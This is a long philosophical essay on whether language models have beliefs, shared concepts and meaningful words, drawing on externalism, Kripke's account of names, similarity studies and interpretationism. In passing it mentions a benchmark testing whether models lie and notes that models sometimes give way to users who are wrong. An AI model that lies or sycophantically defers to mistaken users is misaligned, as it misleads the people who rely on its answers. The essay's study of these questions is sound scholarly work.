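He says that current models don't generally meet these conditions. His waffle example comes from ChatGPT 4.5. In March 2025 he also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It first answered iron and gave its atomic number as 27, then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. But he does not accept step 4. He finds the models' answers very stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France, and thinks it reasonable to say that ChatGPT knows such things.

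Step 1 has support from formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief. Dies and colleagues borrow a theory on which a belief in $P$ is stable if its probability stays at or above some threshold $t$ whenever the believer supposes something else that she doesn't disbelieve:

$$\Pr(P \mid x) \ge t \quad \text{for every such } x$$

A model's belief that Oslo is in Norway fails this test if the model also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. But this kind of stability has nothing to do with wording. To reach step 2, a sceptic must also assume that a stable belief will show up however the question is worded.

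Researchers who test models often assume something similar. A lie contradicts what the speaker believes, so *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether models lie, first has to establish what a model believes, which it does by looking for answers that agree across several related questions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024), Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein treat the crucial question as whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of them. They find models' behavior in games suggestive but not decisive. Both papers use stability as a test that a model might pass, without claiming that every model fails it.

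### Samples from a fixed distribution

Suppose an urn holds 88 white balls and 12 black ones. Someone who draws a ball, puts it back and draws again may get a different colour, although nothing in the urn has changed. Likewise, the hundred users who asked about umbrellas got varying answers from the same weights and scores. Variation between samples therefore doesn't rule out something in the model that recurs.

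The recurring pattern in a model's outputs isn't necessarily a degree of belief, though. Even the combined probability of all the strings that express one opinion partly reflects how often people write them. If a tenth of the pages that name Australia's capital wrongly call it Sydney, a base model might learn to write "Sydney" in a tenth of its samples just by matching that frequency, without being 90% confident that the capital is Canberra.

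Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) contrast models with people in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. In their example, someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University. She can tell him to take the F train in many different words, all expressing the same belief. They argue that no such belief unites the tokens a model chooses from, and that an early choice can change the rest of the answer. At any temperature above zero, a model can therefore give inconsistent answers to the same question.

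A model that can give conflicting answers may do so very rarely. If the score for "Yes" is 10 higher than the score for "No", the temperature formula gives "No" about once in 22,000 samples at temperature 1, and people probably misspeak more often than that. If the gap is 0.1, "No" comes up almost half the time. How often the answers conflict depends on the gap, which is a fixed feature of how the model responds to that prompt. For eggs and waffles the gap is presumably small, and the natural conclusion is that the model has no belief about which is better. That doesn't show that it lacks beliefs about Paris. The argument from variation has to be made topic by topic, so it can't establish the general conclusion in step 4.

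Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, describes a language model as maintaining a distribution over the characters it might be playing, and points out that a user can return to an earlier point in a conversation and run it again from there. If two conflicting samples come from two characters, their disagreement is no more puzzling than a disagreement between two people. But a character that exists only in one run of one conversation can't have beliefs that explain what the model writes in other runs.

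### Changes that a believer should show

Step 2 also needs an exception for answers that change with the evidence, as Schwitzgebel's last condition allows. If an experimenter counts every changed answer as a failure, some models will score lower for reasonable changes, such as revising their advice about umbrellas when the forecast changes.

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue that ChatGPT is not a thinker because thinkers are by nature rational and ChatGPT, if it thinks at all, does not respond correctly to its evidence. This objection could apply even to a model whose answers never varied. *How LLMs might think*, a reply in the journal *Mind & Language*, rejects the argument and suggests that if language models think, they probably do so purely by association, without reasoning. That might preserve the claim that models think, but it gives less support to the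 claim that they have beliefs, because a response triggered by a string of words, whatever the evidence, looks more like a reflex than an opinion.

### The same question in other words

Rewording is the serious case, because a reworded prompt adds no evidence or role that could justify a new answer. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of research that gives psychological tests to language models, reports that models' scores on political tests shift substantially with the required response format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that some models favoured answers in certain positions on the list. Once the researchers corrected for this, the answers to political survey questions could become statistically random. If a model picks an answer because of its position on the list, a belief that taxes should rise does not explain the choice.

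An answer can change for reasons that do not affect the belief behind it. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) discuss a general form of the sceptic's reasoning, which they call the robustness strategy. A student does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but scores no better than chance on everyone else's. The tutor begins to suspect that she memorised the answers or cheated, because real understanding would have carried over to the other tests. A sceptic reasons in the same way about a language model that succeeds at a task and then fails a slightly altered version.

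Grzankowski and colleagues accept the reasoning in principle, but only where a missing ability is the best explanation of the failure. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone knows, from performance, what she shows on a given occasion. A tired speaker makes grammatical mistakes without having forgotten the grammar. Similarly, models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry" because the software may split the word into three pieces, "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model never receives the letters separately. They compare this to poor eyesight.

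Smolin and Wilder apply the same idea to belief, which they treat as a hidden state that each answer reflects imperfectly, with some noise. They found that the most capable models gave highly coherent answers in the settings they tested, which also makes step 3 seem outdated as a claim about models in general.

These exceptions leave a narrower version of step 2. If a system has a belief about some topic, most of its answers on that topic will stay the same when the questions are reworded, unless evidence, a role or some identifiable interference explains the change. This version is much more plausible than the original, and it gives good reason to deny that the models in those political surveys had the opinions the questionnaires were supposed to measure.

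### People are inconsistent too

If inconsistency ruled out beliefs, people would have very few. Patients may feel differently about an operation if the surgeon says that 90% of people survive it than if she says that 10% die, which psychologists call a framing effect. People also judge it more likely that two things are both true than that one of them is. And when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, they readily answer "two", even though the Ark was Noah's.

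People who fall for the Moses question usually know that Noah built the ark, so they have the relevant belief but it doesn't guide their answer. Other beliefs guide action in some settings but not in others. A man may tell every visitor that the kitchen bin is now under the sink and still drop a teabag on the floor where the bin used to stand. Schwitzgebel would call this an in-between case, in which neither "yes" nor "no" is quite the right answer to whether the man believes the bin has moved. He compares beliefs to personality traits. Someone who is outgoing at work and silent everywhere else isn't clearly an extravert, but we don't conclude from such cases that there are no extraverts.

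People's opinions may predict one another no better than they predict actions. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites the political scientist Philip Converse, who argued in 1964 that most people's political beliefs constrain one another only weakly, so an ordinary voter's views on taxes may reveal little about her views on foreign policy. The connections are stronger among people who follow politics closely.

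In Jessica's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue on a statistics blog, an audience objects when a speaker uses the word "beliefs" for language models. The speaker replies that the beliefs researchers get from people also depend on how they ask. One commenter objected that generating text by probabilities is much closer to a complete description of what a language model does than of what a human does.

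### Degree and pattern

A sceptic can grant all of this and reply that the amount of inconsistency matters. Framing may change how a patient feels about surgery, but it won't change which country she thinks she lives in. If all her answers changed with the phrasing, her friends would stop attributing opinions to her too.

The pattern of errors could matter as well. Models have reliably solved an old riddle in which a father dies in a car crash and the surgeon says of the injured son, "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. But some models kept giving that answer when the riddle stated that the mother had died. Grzankowski and colleagues explain this much as they explain the Moses question: a familiar set-up triggers a learned answer too quickly. They admit that people may be less prone to this mistake. So the mechanism may be similar, even though models make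 errors where a person would not.

Researchers have found odd patterns when they instruct models to answer surveys in the role of, say, a 40-year-old nurse. *Latent-Predisposition Personas* reports that these simulated respondents are often too consistent, with opinions on separate issues more closely correlated than real people's. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) finds too little variety within social groups, and answers for groups that are inconsistent with the answers for the whole population. Suppose a model has 60% of women and 40% of men supporting a policy, in a population that is half women, but 70% support overall. In a real population, overall support would have to be 50%. But a person guessing at poll results could easily make the same mistake. These studies measure how well a model portrays other people, so they are only indirect evidence about what the model itself believes.

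Grzankowski and colleagues call the question of how closely a model's pattern must match the human one the specificity problem. People typically feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what a belief is, a system without it has no beliefs, but if making simple assertions is enough, very crude chatbots have them. Most disputes fall between these extremes, so settling them by counting errors requires first deciding which features of human belief are essential.

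The comparison with people shows that a few contradictions aren't enough to rule out beliefs, but it doesn't show that models have them. The rest of the man's life makes it obvious that he has beliefs, so the teabag only raises doubt about what he believes about the bin. With a language model, the question is whether it believes anything at all. The philosopher David Chalmers thinks that models have a "core of consistency". If they do, it will matter more than the contradictions around it.

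### Are the outputs meaningless?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a separate argument that would apply even to a perfectly consistent model:

1. The words someone produces on a particular occasion have a literal meaning only if she has suitable intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these intentions and attitudes.
3. So what language models produce has no literal meaning.

If a language model's outputs are meaningless, they can't contradict each other, and the argument from variation loses its evidence. A sceptic could only say that the outputs would be contradictory if a person had written them.

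Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for premise 1 with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in the window, thinks it is the flying kind of bat and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Most people judge that she said something false, so what her word meant must have depended on what she had in mind. Intentions also settle whom "she" refers to, and whether "Malik is quite tall" compares Malik with other five-year-olds or with everybody. They then argue more generally that marks and sounds have no meaning of their own, and that any string of them could belong to countless possible languages. A speaker's attitudes connect her words to the conventions of one language, such as British English, in which "boot" can mean part of a car.

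The intentions needn't be elaborate or conscious. Sita intends the animal if the thought that leads her to speak contains her concept of the animal. They defend premise 2 by saying that a language model has nothing comparable. Software splits text into tokens that often aren't units of meaning, and it represents "bat" by the same list of numbers, or vector, whichever kind of bat is meant. Training teaches the model to predict tokens, so if it has any beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together.

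Hattiangadi and Schoubye explain why the outputs seem meaningful by comparing them to an ant's trail that happens to spell out a sentence. A passer-by can hardly help reading it, and she gives it what they call ersatz meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. The pretence can be useful. If a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals by mentioning bats, a reader who takes "bats" to mean the animals may learn something true.

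Some philosophers dispute premise 1. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a speaker can refer to the mathematician Peano without knowing anything true about him, if she picked up the name from a community that uses it for him. The same might be true of a model trained on that community's writing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing a name requires an intention to use it as others do. In Saul Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. He got the name from other people, but he isn't using it to refer to the emperor.

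Lederman and Mahowald instead compare language models to photocopiers. A photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the photocopier intends nothing, and a model's outputs might inherit meaning from its training text in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier has to preserve the meaning of what it copies. They imagine a community whose sentences look exactly like English but mean very different things. A model trained on that community's writing would have the same weights and outputs as one trained on English, so the meaning of the text seems to make no difference to the model. But something similar is true of a reader who knows Peano only from a web page. If the page had been about another man of that name, her internal state could have been the same, but she would have been referring to him.

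Premise 2 looks more vulnerable. The claim that "bat" always has the same vector is true only at the start of the calculation. Current chatbots use transformers, networks in which each layer adjusts a token's vector based on the tokens before it. By the later layers, "bat" has different vectors after "cricket" and after "vampire", and these affect what the model writes next. This at least partly meets Hattiangadi and Schoubye's demand for an internal state that distinguishes the two kinds of bat and helps explain the words. Their point about training also comes close to the redescription fallacy, because what a system was trained to predict doesn't settle what it learned.

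Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still argue that any set of vectors allows infinitely many interpretations. But the same is true of any pattern of firing in Sita's brain, if we ignore everything outside it. If her concept is about bats because bats have affected her, directly or through what other people say, then the dispute depends on whether training on human writing gives a model's internal states the same kind of connection to bats. Their argument doesn't settle that, because they assume that such training supplies only facts about tokens.

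### Shanahan's warning about "believes"

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, published within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Shanahan (2022) urged people to be careful with words like "believes". He imagines Alice asking her friend Bob which country is to the south of Rwanda. Bob says he thinks it's Burundi. She then asks a simple chatbot called BOT, which gives the same answer. The example raises the question of whether both of them knew it.

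BOT is built on a model that predicts which words are likely to come next. Shanahan argued that knowing "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" isn't the same as knowing where Burundi is. The word "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", but the completed phrase doesn't state a fact that anyone could know. He thought the complete chatbot had a better claim to beliefs than the model alone, but that a simple chatbot still had none "properly speaking", because it had no way to check its words against anything, whereas Bob can look at a map, ask someone or argue the point. Shanahan didn't mind people saying that BOT "knows" things, in the way they say that a phone "thinks" it is in the car park. He also left open whether such words might apply literally to some later system built on a language model.

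None of this depends on varying answers. BOT could say "Burundi" every time, in every wording, and Shanahan's objection would be exactly as strong.

Shanahan's claim was about when the word "belief" is appropriate. Many readers took him to mean that a language model is just a next-word predictor and so could never have beliefs, but in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says that he doesn't hold that view and wishes he had phrased some sentences more carefully. He thinks the word originally belongs to situations where someone finds something out and adjusts what she does. For example, a person can go and check whether a pot is full of water, which a chatbot that only exchanges text cannot do.

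He arranges systems on a scale, from the bare model to the chatbot, then to systems that take in images, systems that fetch web pages or run code, and finally robots or characters in a virtual world. The word needs fewer caveats at each stage, but he doesn't say at what point it needs none. Many chatbots can now do most of what he lists, apart from having a body. For example, a chatbot can look up a map of central Africa and correct its answer about Rwanda, which BOT could not do.

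## The case that language models share our concepts by using our language

Most people who talk about Burundi have never been there. They learned the name from teachers, atlases and news reports, and that seems to be enough for them to have thoughts about the country. Perhaps a language model, which has never been there either, can acquire concepts in the same way. The argument that it can relies on social externalism, the view that what a person's concept is about depends partly on the person's language community.

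### Arthritis, elms and beeches

In a 1979 example from Tyler Burge, a man has had arthritis in his wrists and fingers for years and knows a fair amount about it. When his thigh starts to ache, he tells his doctor he's afraid the arthritis has spread. She explains that arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so he can't have it in his thigh, and he takes her word for it. The obvious description is that he falsely believed he had arthritis in his thigh. He could have believed this only if he had the concept ARTHRITIS, even though he misunderstood what arthritis is.

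Burge then imagines that the man grew up in a community where everyone, including the doctors, uses "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments, some of which occur in the thigh. He says the same sentence, but now it may well be true, and the thought it expresses is not about arthritis. His body and inner life are the same in both stories, so the difference must come from the people around him.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use Hilary Putnam's example of elms and beeches to explain externalism to computer scientists. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech and have the same beliefs about both. If such a speaker points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has still said something false, so her word "beech" must refer to beeches. It does so partly because of the word's history in her community. Putnam also thought she defers to people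 who know about trees, using "beech" for whatever they use it for.

In Putnam's best-known case, a distant planet has a liquid that looks, tastes and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, people there say the same things about "water" as people here and draw the same conclusions, but they are talking about a different liquid. So two speakers can reason alike and still refer to different things.

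### Butlin's argument about machines

In 2021 the philosopher Patrick Butlin asked what a machine would need to understand a sentence like "I have a rash". He separated three ways two people's concepts can differ. He used "content" to mean only what a concept refers to. A "conception" is the information someone connects with a concept, so a Leibniz scholar and a beginner have different conceptions of Leibniz. "Cognitive significance" distinguishes an astronomer's concept HESPERUS from her concept PHOSPHORUS, even though both refer to Venus. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance if it is simply obvious to the thinker that they are about the same thing.

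Social externalism explains how people with very different conceptions can have concepts with the same content. But it applies only to someone who has concepts, so Butlin first had to ask whether a machine could have any.

He thought this depended on what the machine is for. On the theory he used, a part of a system represents rashes only if that part's job is to carry information about rashes, and the jobs of the parts depend on the job of the whole. A medical chatbot is supposed to find out what is wrong with a patient. It will probably keep some record of the patient's symptoms, and the quality of its advice will tend to depend on how accurate that record is. So some of its parts would represent skin and rashes. GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, had only the job of continuing a text in a probable way, and for that it needed information about words.

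But GPT-3 could answer trivia questions. It got 64.3% right on one test without seeing any examples first. Butlin replied that a model can name the king before John if it represents that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common, and that such a model would also repeat common mistakes. Nor did it matter to him that people use GPT-3 for practical tasks, because he counted only the purposes that shaped a machine. (Someone who opens a paint tin with a screwdriver doesn't change what screwdrivers are for.)

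A system with concepts must also be able to recombine them. If it can represent a swollen ankle and a red abdomen, it should be able to represent a red ankle. Butlin saw no obstacle to a chatbot doing this, and he expected a good chatbot to form hypotheses too, such as that a patient with a rash has shingles.

A chatbot that has concepts could then get the content of those concepts from our words. If it calls a marker-pen drawing on someone's arm a "tattoo" and changes its use of the word when the user corrects it, it defers much as Burge's patient does. It could also keep track of headaches through what people tell it, just as someone who can't recognise a curlew can rely on a friend who can.

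A chatbot's understanding of headaches is incomplete in an unusual way, because it may know everything in the textbook but lacks the experience of having one, which everyone else has. Some philosophers think that certain concepts, such as PAIN, are available only to those who have had the experience. Butlin doubted that such concepts exist. He thought that even if they do, a machine could have another concept of pain that was good enough for understanding the word, and he pointed out that blind people seem to understand "red".

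### Do today's agents change the verdict?

People now mostly use language models as chatbots, or as agents that search the web and run programs, and developers train these systems to do more than continue text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) discusses a proposal by Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière that this extra training connects a model to the world. On their view, if people rate a chatbot's answers for truth and developers adjust the weights accordingly, the chatbot acquires the function of matching its answers to the facts.

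Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal procedure should determine whether a model has meaningful states, when pretraining accounts for most of what impresses us. This objection seems weak on Butlin's terms, because what matters there is which purposes shaped the system, and a small adjustment can serve a new purpose. The objection also relies on experience with GPT-3, and developers have since put far more effort into training models after pretraining, for instance by rewarding them when the programs they write pass tests.

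Another difficulty is that the new functions may not extend to every concept. An agent trained to repair software has functions that concern files and errors, but it doesn't follow that anything in it represents rashes. A general assistant is a better candidate if its training rewarded true answers on many topics, not just answers that sounded right to raters. So Butlin's reasoning now supports crediting many of the systems people use with our concepts, though perhaps not with every one. Grindrod mentions that Butlin has since modified his position.

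### What sameness of reference can explain

If this is right, chatbots and people share reference, the weakest of Lalumera's three grades of publicity, but changes of prompt hardly threaten it. Suppose a chatbot recommends beech for a garden bench, then advises against it when the user rewords the question. Both answers are about beech, because the community's use of the word settles what it refers to, and no single output can change that.

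This also helps the sceptic about beliefs, who wants to say that the two answers contradict each other. They do so only if "beech" refers to the same wood in both. If the conclusions a model drew on each occasion fixed what its words meant, the answers would not contradict each other.

But we can't predict the chatbot's answer from what its words refer to, just as we couldn't predict from reference that Oedipus would marry Jocasta. Burge's patient worried about arthritis in his thigh because he thought people could get it there. His doctor would never have had that worry, although her concept refers to the same disease. A user who knows that a chatbot's "arthritis" refers to arthritis knows what its advice is about and how to check it, but can't predict from this what the advice will be.

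Reference is better at explaining why an action succeeds. An agent that orders "beech" planks from a timber merchant's website will receive beech, even if it can't recognize beech in a photograph. The order succeeds because the merchant uses the word as everyone else does. A customer who can't tell elms from beeches relies on the same shared usage.

Deference could also support some predictions, since a speaker who defers to experts will change how she uses a word when one corrects her. Chatbots fit this pattern imperfectly, because a user's correction lasts only while it remains in the context window, and models sometimes give way to users who are wrong. A chatbot that agrees with Burge's patient that he has arthritis in his thigh is deferring to the user, whereas Putnam had deference to experts in mind.

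### Do a chatbot's names refer?

Much of the recent debate is about proper names. On Saul Kripke's account, the name "Peano" refers to Peano if a chain of speakers connects its present use to the occasion when someone first gave him the name. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that this undermines the common objection that language models can't refer to things because they receive only strings of symbols, which can't determine reference on their own. The strings in the training text have histories that connect them to things, and a speaker can use a name to refer without knowing its history. Whether a model can do the same depends on whether it belongs to the community that uses the name. Mandelkern and Linzen think that models look more like members of that community than like ants whose trails in the sand happen to form words, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

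Kripke also required each speaker in the chain to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did. Requiring speakers to intend to refer to whoever fits their beliefs would give the wrong result even for people. A student whose only belief about Peano is that he proved arithmetic incomplete would then be referring to Gödel, who actually proved it, rather than to Peano. Speakers may still need a much less demanding intention, just to go along with the community, and Mandelkern and Linzen know of no clear argument that a model could or couldn't have one.

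Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that a language model couldn't defer to other speakers in using a word. On their view, a student defers in using "Peano" because she acquired a concept from a web page and that concept explains her later use of the name. They deny that models acquire concepts at all. They do describe a case in which what a speaker reports depends on what someone else meant. Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and repeats the remark without knowing which kind of bat the first speaker meant. A model's case is harder, because it learned the word from many speakers who meant different things, so there is no single speaker whose meaning it could be passing on.

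Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that a language model's design can replace the intention to use a name as others use it. He assumes for the sake of argument that models have no mental states. Kripke needed the intention to exclude people who take an old name and start a new practice with it, such as someone who names an aardvark Napoleon. In Koch's view, a model isn't free to do this, because its designers built it to use words as the training texts use them.

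In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning (Reply to Koch)* (2025), Mitchell Green calls this strategy needlessly controversial. He objects that models handle words as vectors, which people presumably don't, and that a model can't describe a beach ball in front of it as red. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch answers that he was talking about what designers built models to do, regardless of the mechanism. He adds that Kripke's theory never required a speaker to recognise what she refers to, and that someone unable to apologise could still use names.

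Green starts from grammar. He can say "Mbwa anabweka" without knowing what it means, and "mbwa" still refers to dogs as long as his utterance is sensitive to the fact that it is a Swahili sentence with a noun and a verb. Dust that settled in the same shape by chance would contain no words. Language models are good at grammar, so their words should keep their usual meanings too. Koch replies that being good at grammar isn't enough. If a competent English speaker's cough sounds exactly like "go", she hasn't said the word, because she didn't intend to. Green's account therefore seems to require an intention as much as Kripke's does.

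*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* rejects Koch's chain but keeps his conclusion. Training uses people's posts only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might count how often "and" occurs in Kant without caring what Kant meant. So the model doesn't take over a name from anyone as a listener does. Its outputs can still be true or false because its designers meant it to produce true answers, just as a thermostat, which also has no intentions, displays a truth when it shows the right temperature.

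The claim about training rests partly on ChatGPT's answer when asked how it works, which is poor evidence because a model's account of itself largely repeats what people have written about such models. But the disagreement with Koch is smaller than it looks. In both views, reference depends on the system's design and on the fact that people meant something when they wrote the training text.

Design must also determine which bearer of a shared name a model refers to on a given occasion, not just keep the name attached to its usual bearers. Millions of people are called Muhammad. Hattiangadi and Schoubye worry that if a model's "Muhammad" refers to whoever is the main source of its information, it may refer to a famous boxer even when the model is telling a different Muhammad his credit score. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives an example that suggests an answer. A father and son called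 Samuel share an email account, and their bank sends each of them automatic messages. Nobody at the bank is thinking of either man, but each message is about one of them, and the bank's records determine which. A customer's details in the prompt could likewise determine which Muhammad a chatbot refers to.

### Words that refer and systems that think

Even if a chatbot's names refer, it doesn't follow that the chatbot shares our concepts. A concept is part of a thought, and the name "Burundi" in an atlas refers to the country although the atlas has no thoughts about it. Mandelkern and Linzen explicitly ask only about the words and leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything, as does Koch.

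Grindrod most clearly separates meaningful words from meaningful mental states. He adapts Gareth Evans's distinction between "producers", who can add information about a named object from their own dealings with it, and "consumers", who only use the name and the information that goes with it. Everyone today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models' words are meaningful because the models are consumers of every name they use. Evans thought that even consumers must intend to take part in the practice of using the name, but Grindrod drops this requirement. He also denies that a model with only pretraining has meaningful mental states, so on his view such a model could produce true sentences about Burundi without believing any of them.

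Pepp similarly holds, in *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, that a person's words get their meaning partly from the language and partly from the person's beliefs and intentions, while a model's words get theirs from the language alone. If so, a model's words can have public meanings even if the model has no beliefs or intentions. To show that the model also shares our concepts, we need something like Butlin's argument about function, or evidence that something in the model plays the role of a concept.

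### Do models organise concepts as people do?

Predicting behaviour requires Lalumera's middle grade of concept sharing, in which concepts have the same reference and similar cognitive content. Psychologists can measure part of this by asking people which things are alike and using the answers to work out how their concepts are arranged. They can now ask a model the same questions.

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023), in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, used three tasks to compare people with GPT-3 on 30 concepts, half tools and half reptiles or amphibians. The first task was to list features and then check which features apply to which things, with human data from Dutch-speaking students in Belgium. In the second, 18 people in the United States made 3,600 choices about which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. In the last,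 ten people rated the similarity of all 435 pairs from 1 to 7. For each task, the researchers placed the concepts on a three-dimensional map, with similar things close together, and calculated how much of the variation in one map's distances was explained by another map.

| Tasks compared | People | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Features and choices | 96% | 72% |
| Features and ratings | 84% | Under 50% |
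| Choices and ratings | 72% | Under 50% |

The human maps agreed well with each other, even though they came from different people, partly in different languages. GPT-3's maps agreed less well with each other, and its feature map was closer to the one from students in Belgium, accounting for 89% of the variation in it, than to the map based on GPT-3's own ratings.

Suresh and colleagues suggest that people have a conceptual "core" that stays largely the same across tasks, and that GPT-3 may lack one because it computes each word's meaning from the surrounding text. The results fit that explanation, but most of the disagreement involves the ratings, so GPT-3 may simply have been bad at using a seven-point scale. When the researchers had some models reason step by step, the models' maps became more like the human ones, but only some of the models became more consistent across tasks. GPT-3 is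 also far behind current systems, and 30 concrete objects are a small part of anyone's vocabulary.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, studied language models' internal representations as well as their answers. In a reverse-dictionary task, they showed a model descriptions paired with the right words, then asked it to supply the word for a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time after one example and 89.5% after 24.

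When Xu and colleagues gave the model only one example, which paired the test description with a wrong label, the model repeated that label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly ignored the wrong label and gave the proper word, so it wasn't just copying.

They then recorded the vector that the model formed for each description and calculated how similar every pair of vectors was. They compared the pattern of similarities for each set of examples with the pattern the model formed after 120 examples. The correlation was 0.80 with one example and 0.97 with 24, so once the model had a modest amount of context, changing the examples made little difference to how its concepts were related. Across 67 models, those that did well on the task had patterns similar to one another's, while the patterns of the weak models differed in many ways.

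The patterns matched human judgments fairly well too. Similarities between the vectors correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of word pairs, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. The vectors also predicted people's ratings on particular scales, such as how fast various animals are, with a correlation above 0.5 for 48 of 52 scales. They were less good at predicting which of three pictured objects people would pick as the odd one out, getting 52% right when guessing would get 33% and the level of agreement between people limited accuracy to about 68%. They did worst where people had chosen mainly by colour or texture, as one would expect of a system that learned from text.

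This result is compatible with the 2023 one. Suresh and colleagues changed the task and compared the model's answers, while Xu and colleagues kept the task and changed the examples. A model could have a stable arrangement of concepts and still not use it when asked for a rating from 1 to 7. Xu and colleagues say that models don't necessarily draw on these representations when they generate ordinary text. For explaining behaviour, this is the main gap in the evidence, because a concept that the model has but doesn't use can't explain what it writes.

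*Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) extends the comparison to 77 open models, comparing about 35,000 similarity choices from each with existing human data. Because all the choices come from one kind of task, the results are better evidence of which models resemble people than of whether a given model is consistent across tasks.

It is also questionable whether similar patterns show that concepts are shared. Xu and colleagues take their results to support the theory that a concept gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object to such theories because many different things can share a structure. A circuit that turns on a lamp only when two switches are both on has the same structure as the rules for "and", but it isn't about sentences. Putnam's distant planet raises the same problem, because people's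 concepts there are related just as ours are but refer to a different liquid.

Social externalism could supply the shared reference that the patterns leave out. To compare a model's MOON with a person's, the researchers first had to match them, which they did using the English word and its dictionary description. If the word refers to the same thing for both, the researchers have the fixed point that Fodor said every measure of similarity needs, and can then ask how alike the two conceptions are. If the word refers but nothing in the model does, they have compared a person's concept with a pattern that merely resembles one.

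## The case that beliefs are patterns in behaviour, and whose behaviour counts

Interpretationists think that whether a system has beliefs, desires and intentions depends on how well these explain its behaviour. Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson developed this view from the 1970s on. It rejects the idea that a belief is something inside the believer, which would make it matter a great deal whether anything inside a model refers to the moon. To find out whether a chatbot believes that the moon orbits the Earth, an interpretationist looks at what the chatbot does on many occasions, and doesn't have to look inside it.

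Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, mention two attractions of the view that beliefs are patterns in behaviour. Ancient people were often right about what their neighbours believed and wanted, although they were badly wrong about biology. And if aliens acted much as we do, they could plausibly have beliefs whatever was in their heads.

But if beliefs are patterns in behaviour, we need to know whose behaviour counts. That is easy with a neighbour, but harder with a language model, which runs on many machines, in thousands of conversations at once, and sometimes plays contradictory roles.

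### What counts as explaining well

A woman buys a coffee because she wants one and believes the café sells it. This explanation also lets us predict that she won't want another after her third cup and that she may be back tomorrow. Atomic physics could in principle predict all this more accurately, but nobody could do the calculation. By contrast, saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground doesn't help us predict when it will fall.

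Lederman and Mahowald use these cases to illustrate three criteria for a good explanation. It makes accurate predictions, it makes them in many circumstances that we can specify independently, and the predictions are easy to work out. How well it has to do overall may depend on how well rival explanations do. It doesn't have to explain all behaviour, since beliefs and desires don't explain why people shiver or make slips of the tongue.

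A thermostat shows why the competition matters. If we say that it believes the room is cold and wants it warmer, we predict its behaviour correctly. But "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" gives the same predictions just as easily, so the belief adds nothing. Dennett saw no sharp line between thermostats and believers, and an interpretationist can accept that some very simple systems have beliefs. Comparing the two explanations still gives a reason to care less about the thermostat's beliefs than about the woman's.

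Lookup tables fail for a similar reason. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, might fool someone for an hour, but Lederman and Mahowald say that treating it as a lookup table predicts its behaviour, including its mistakes, better than attributing beliefs to it. A much bigger table would be harder to exclude. If it held a sensible reply for every possible hour-long conversation, nobody could use the table itself to make predictions, and attributing beliefs would be the only practical way to explain its behaviour. An interpretationist would have to accept that the table has beliefs or add a condition about how the behaviour is produced.

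The view also has to exclude beliefs that an interpreter makes up afterwards. If a chatbot prefers eggs at ten o'clock and waffles at five past, we can always say it changed its mind, but then any sequence of answers would fit some sequence of beliefs. Dennett's idea of a "real pattern" helps to exclude such beliefs. A pattern is real in his sense if it allows a shorter description of the data than writing everything out.

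Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 yes-or-no questions about Australia's capital, and a believer in Canberra would say "yes" to half of them. The full record of answers takes 100 bits. If only two answers fail to fit the belief, the researcher can write down the belief and list the exceptions. Leaving aside the few words that state the belief, this takes

$$\log_2 101 + \log_2 \binom{100}{2} \approx 6.7 + 12.3 = 19 \text{ bits}$$

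The first term gives the number of exceptions, and the second identifies them. If 50 answers fail to fit, the same method takes 103 bits, more than the full record, so attributing the belief doesn't shorten the description. The description "it always says yes" would also get 50 answers wrong, which is why the researcher should include questions to which a believer would say "no".

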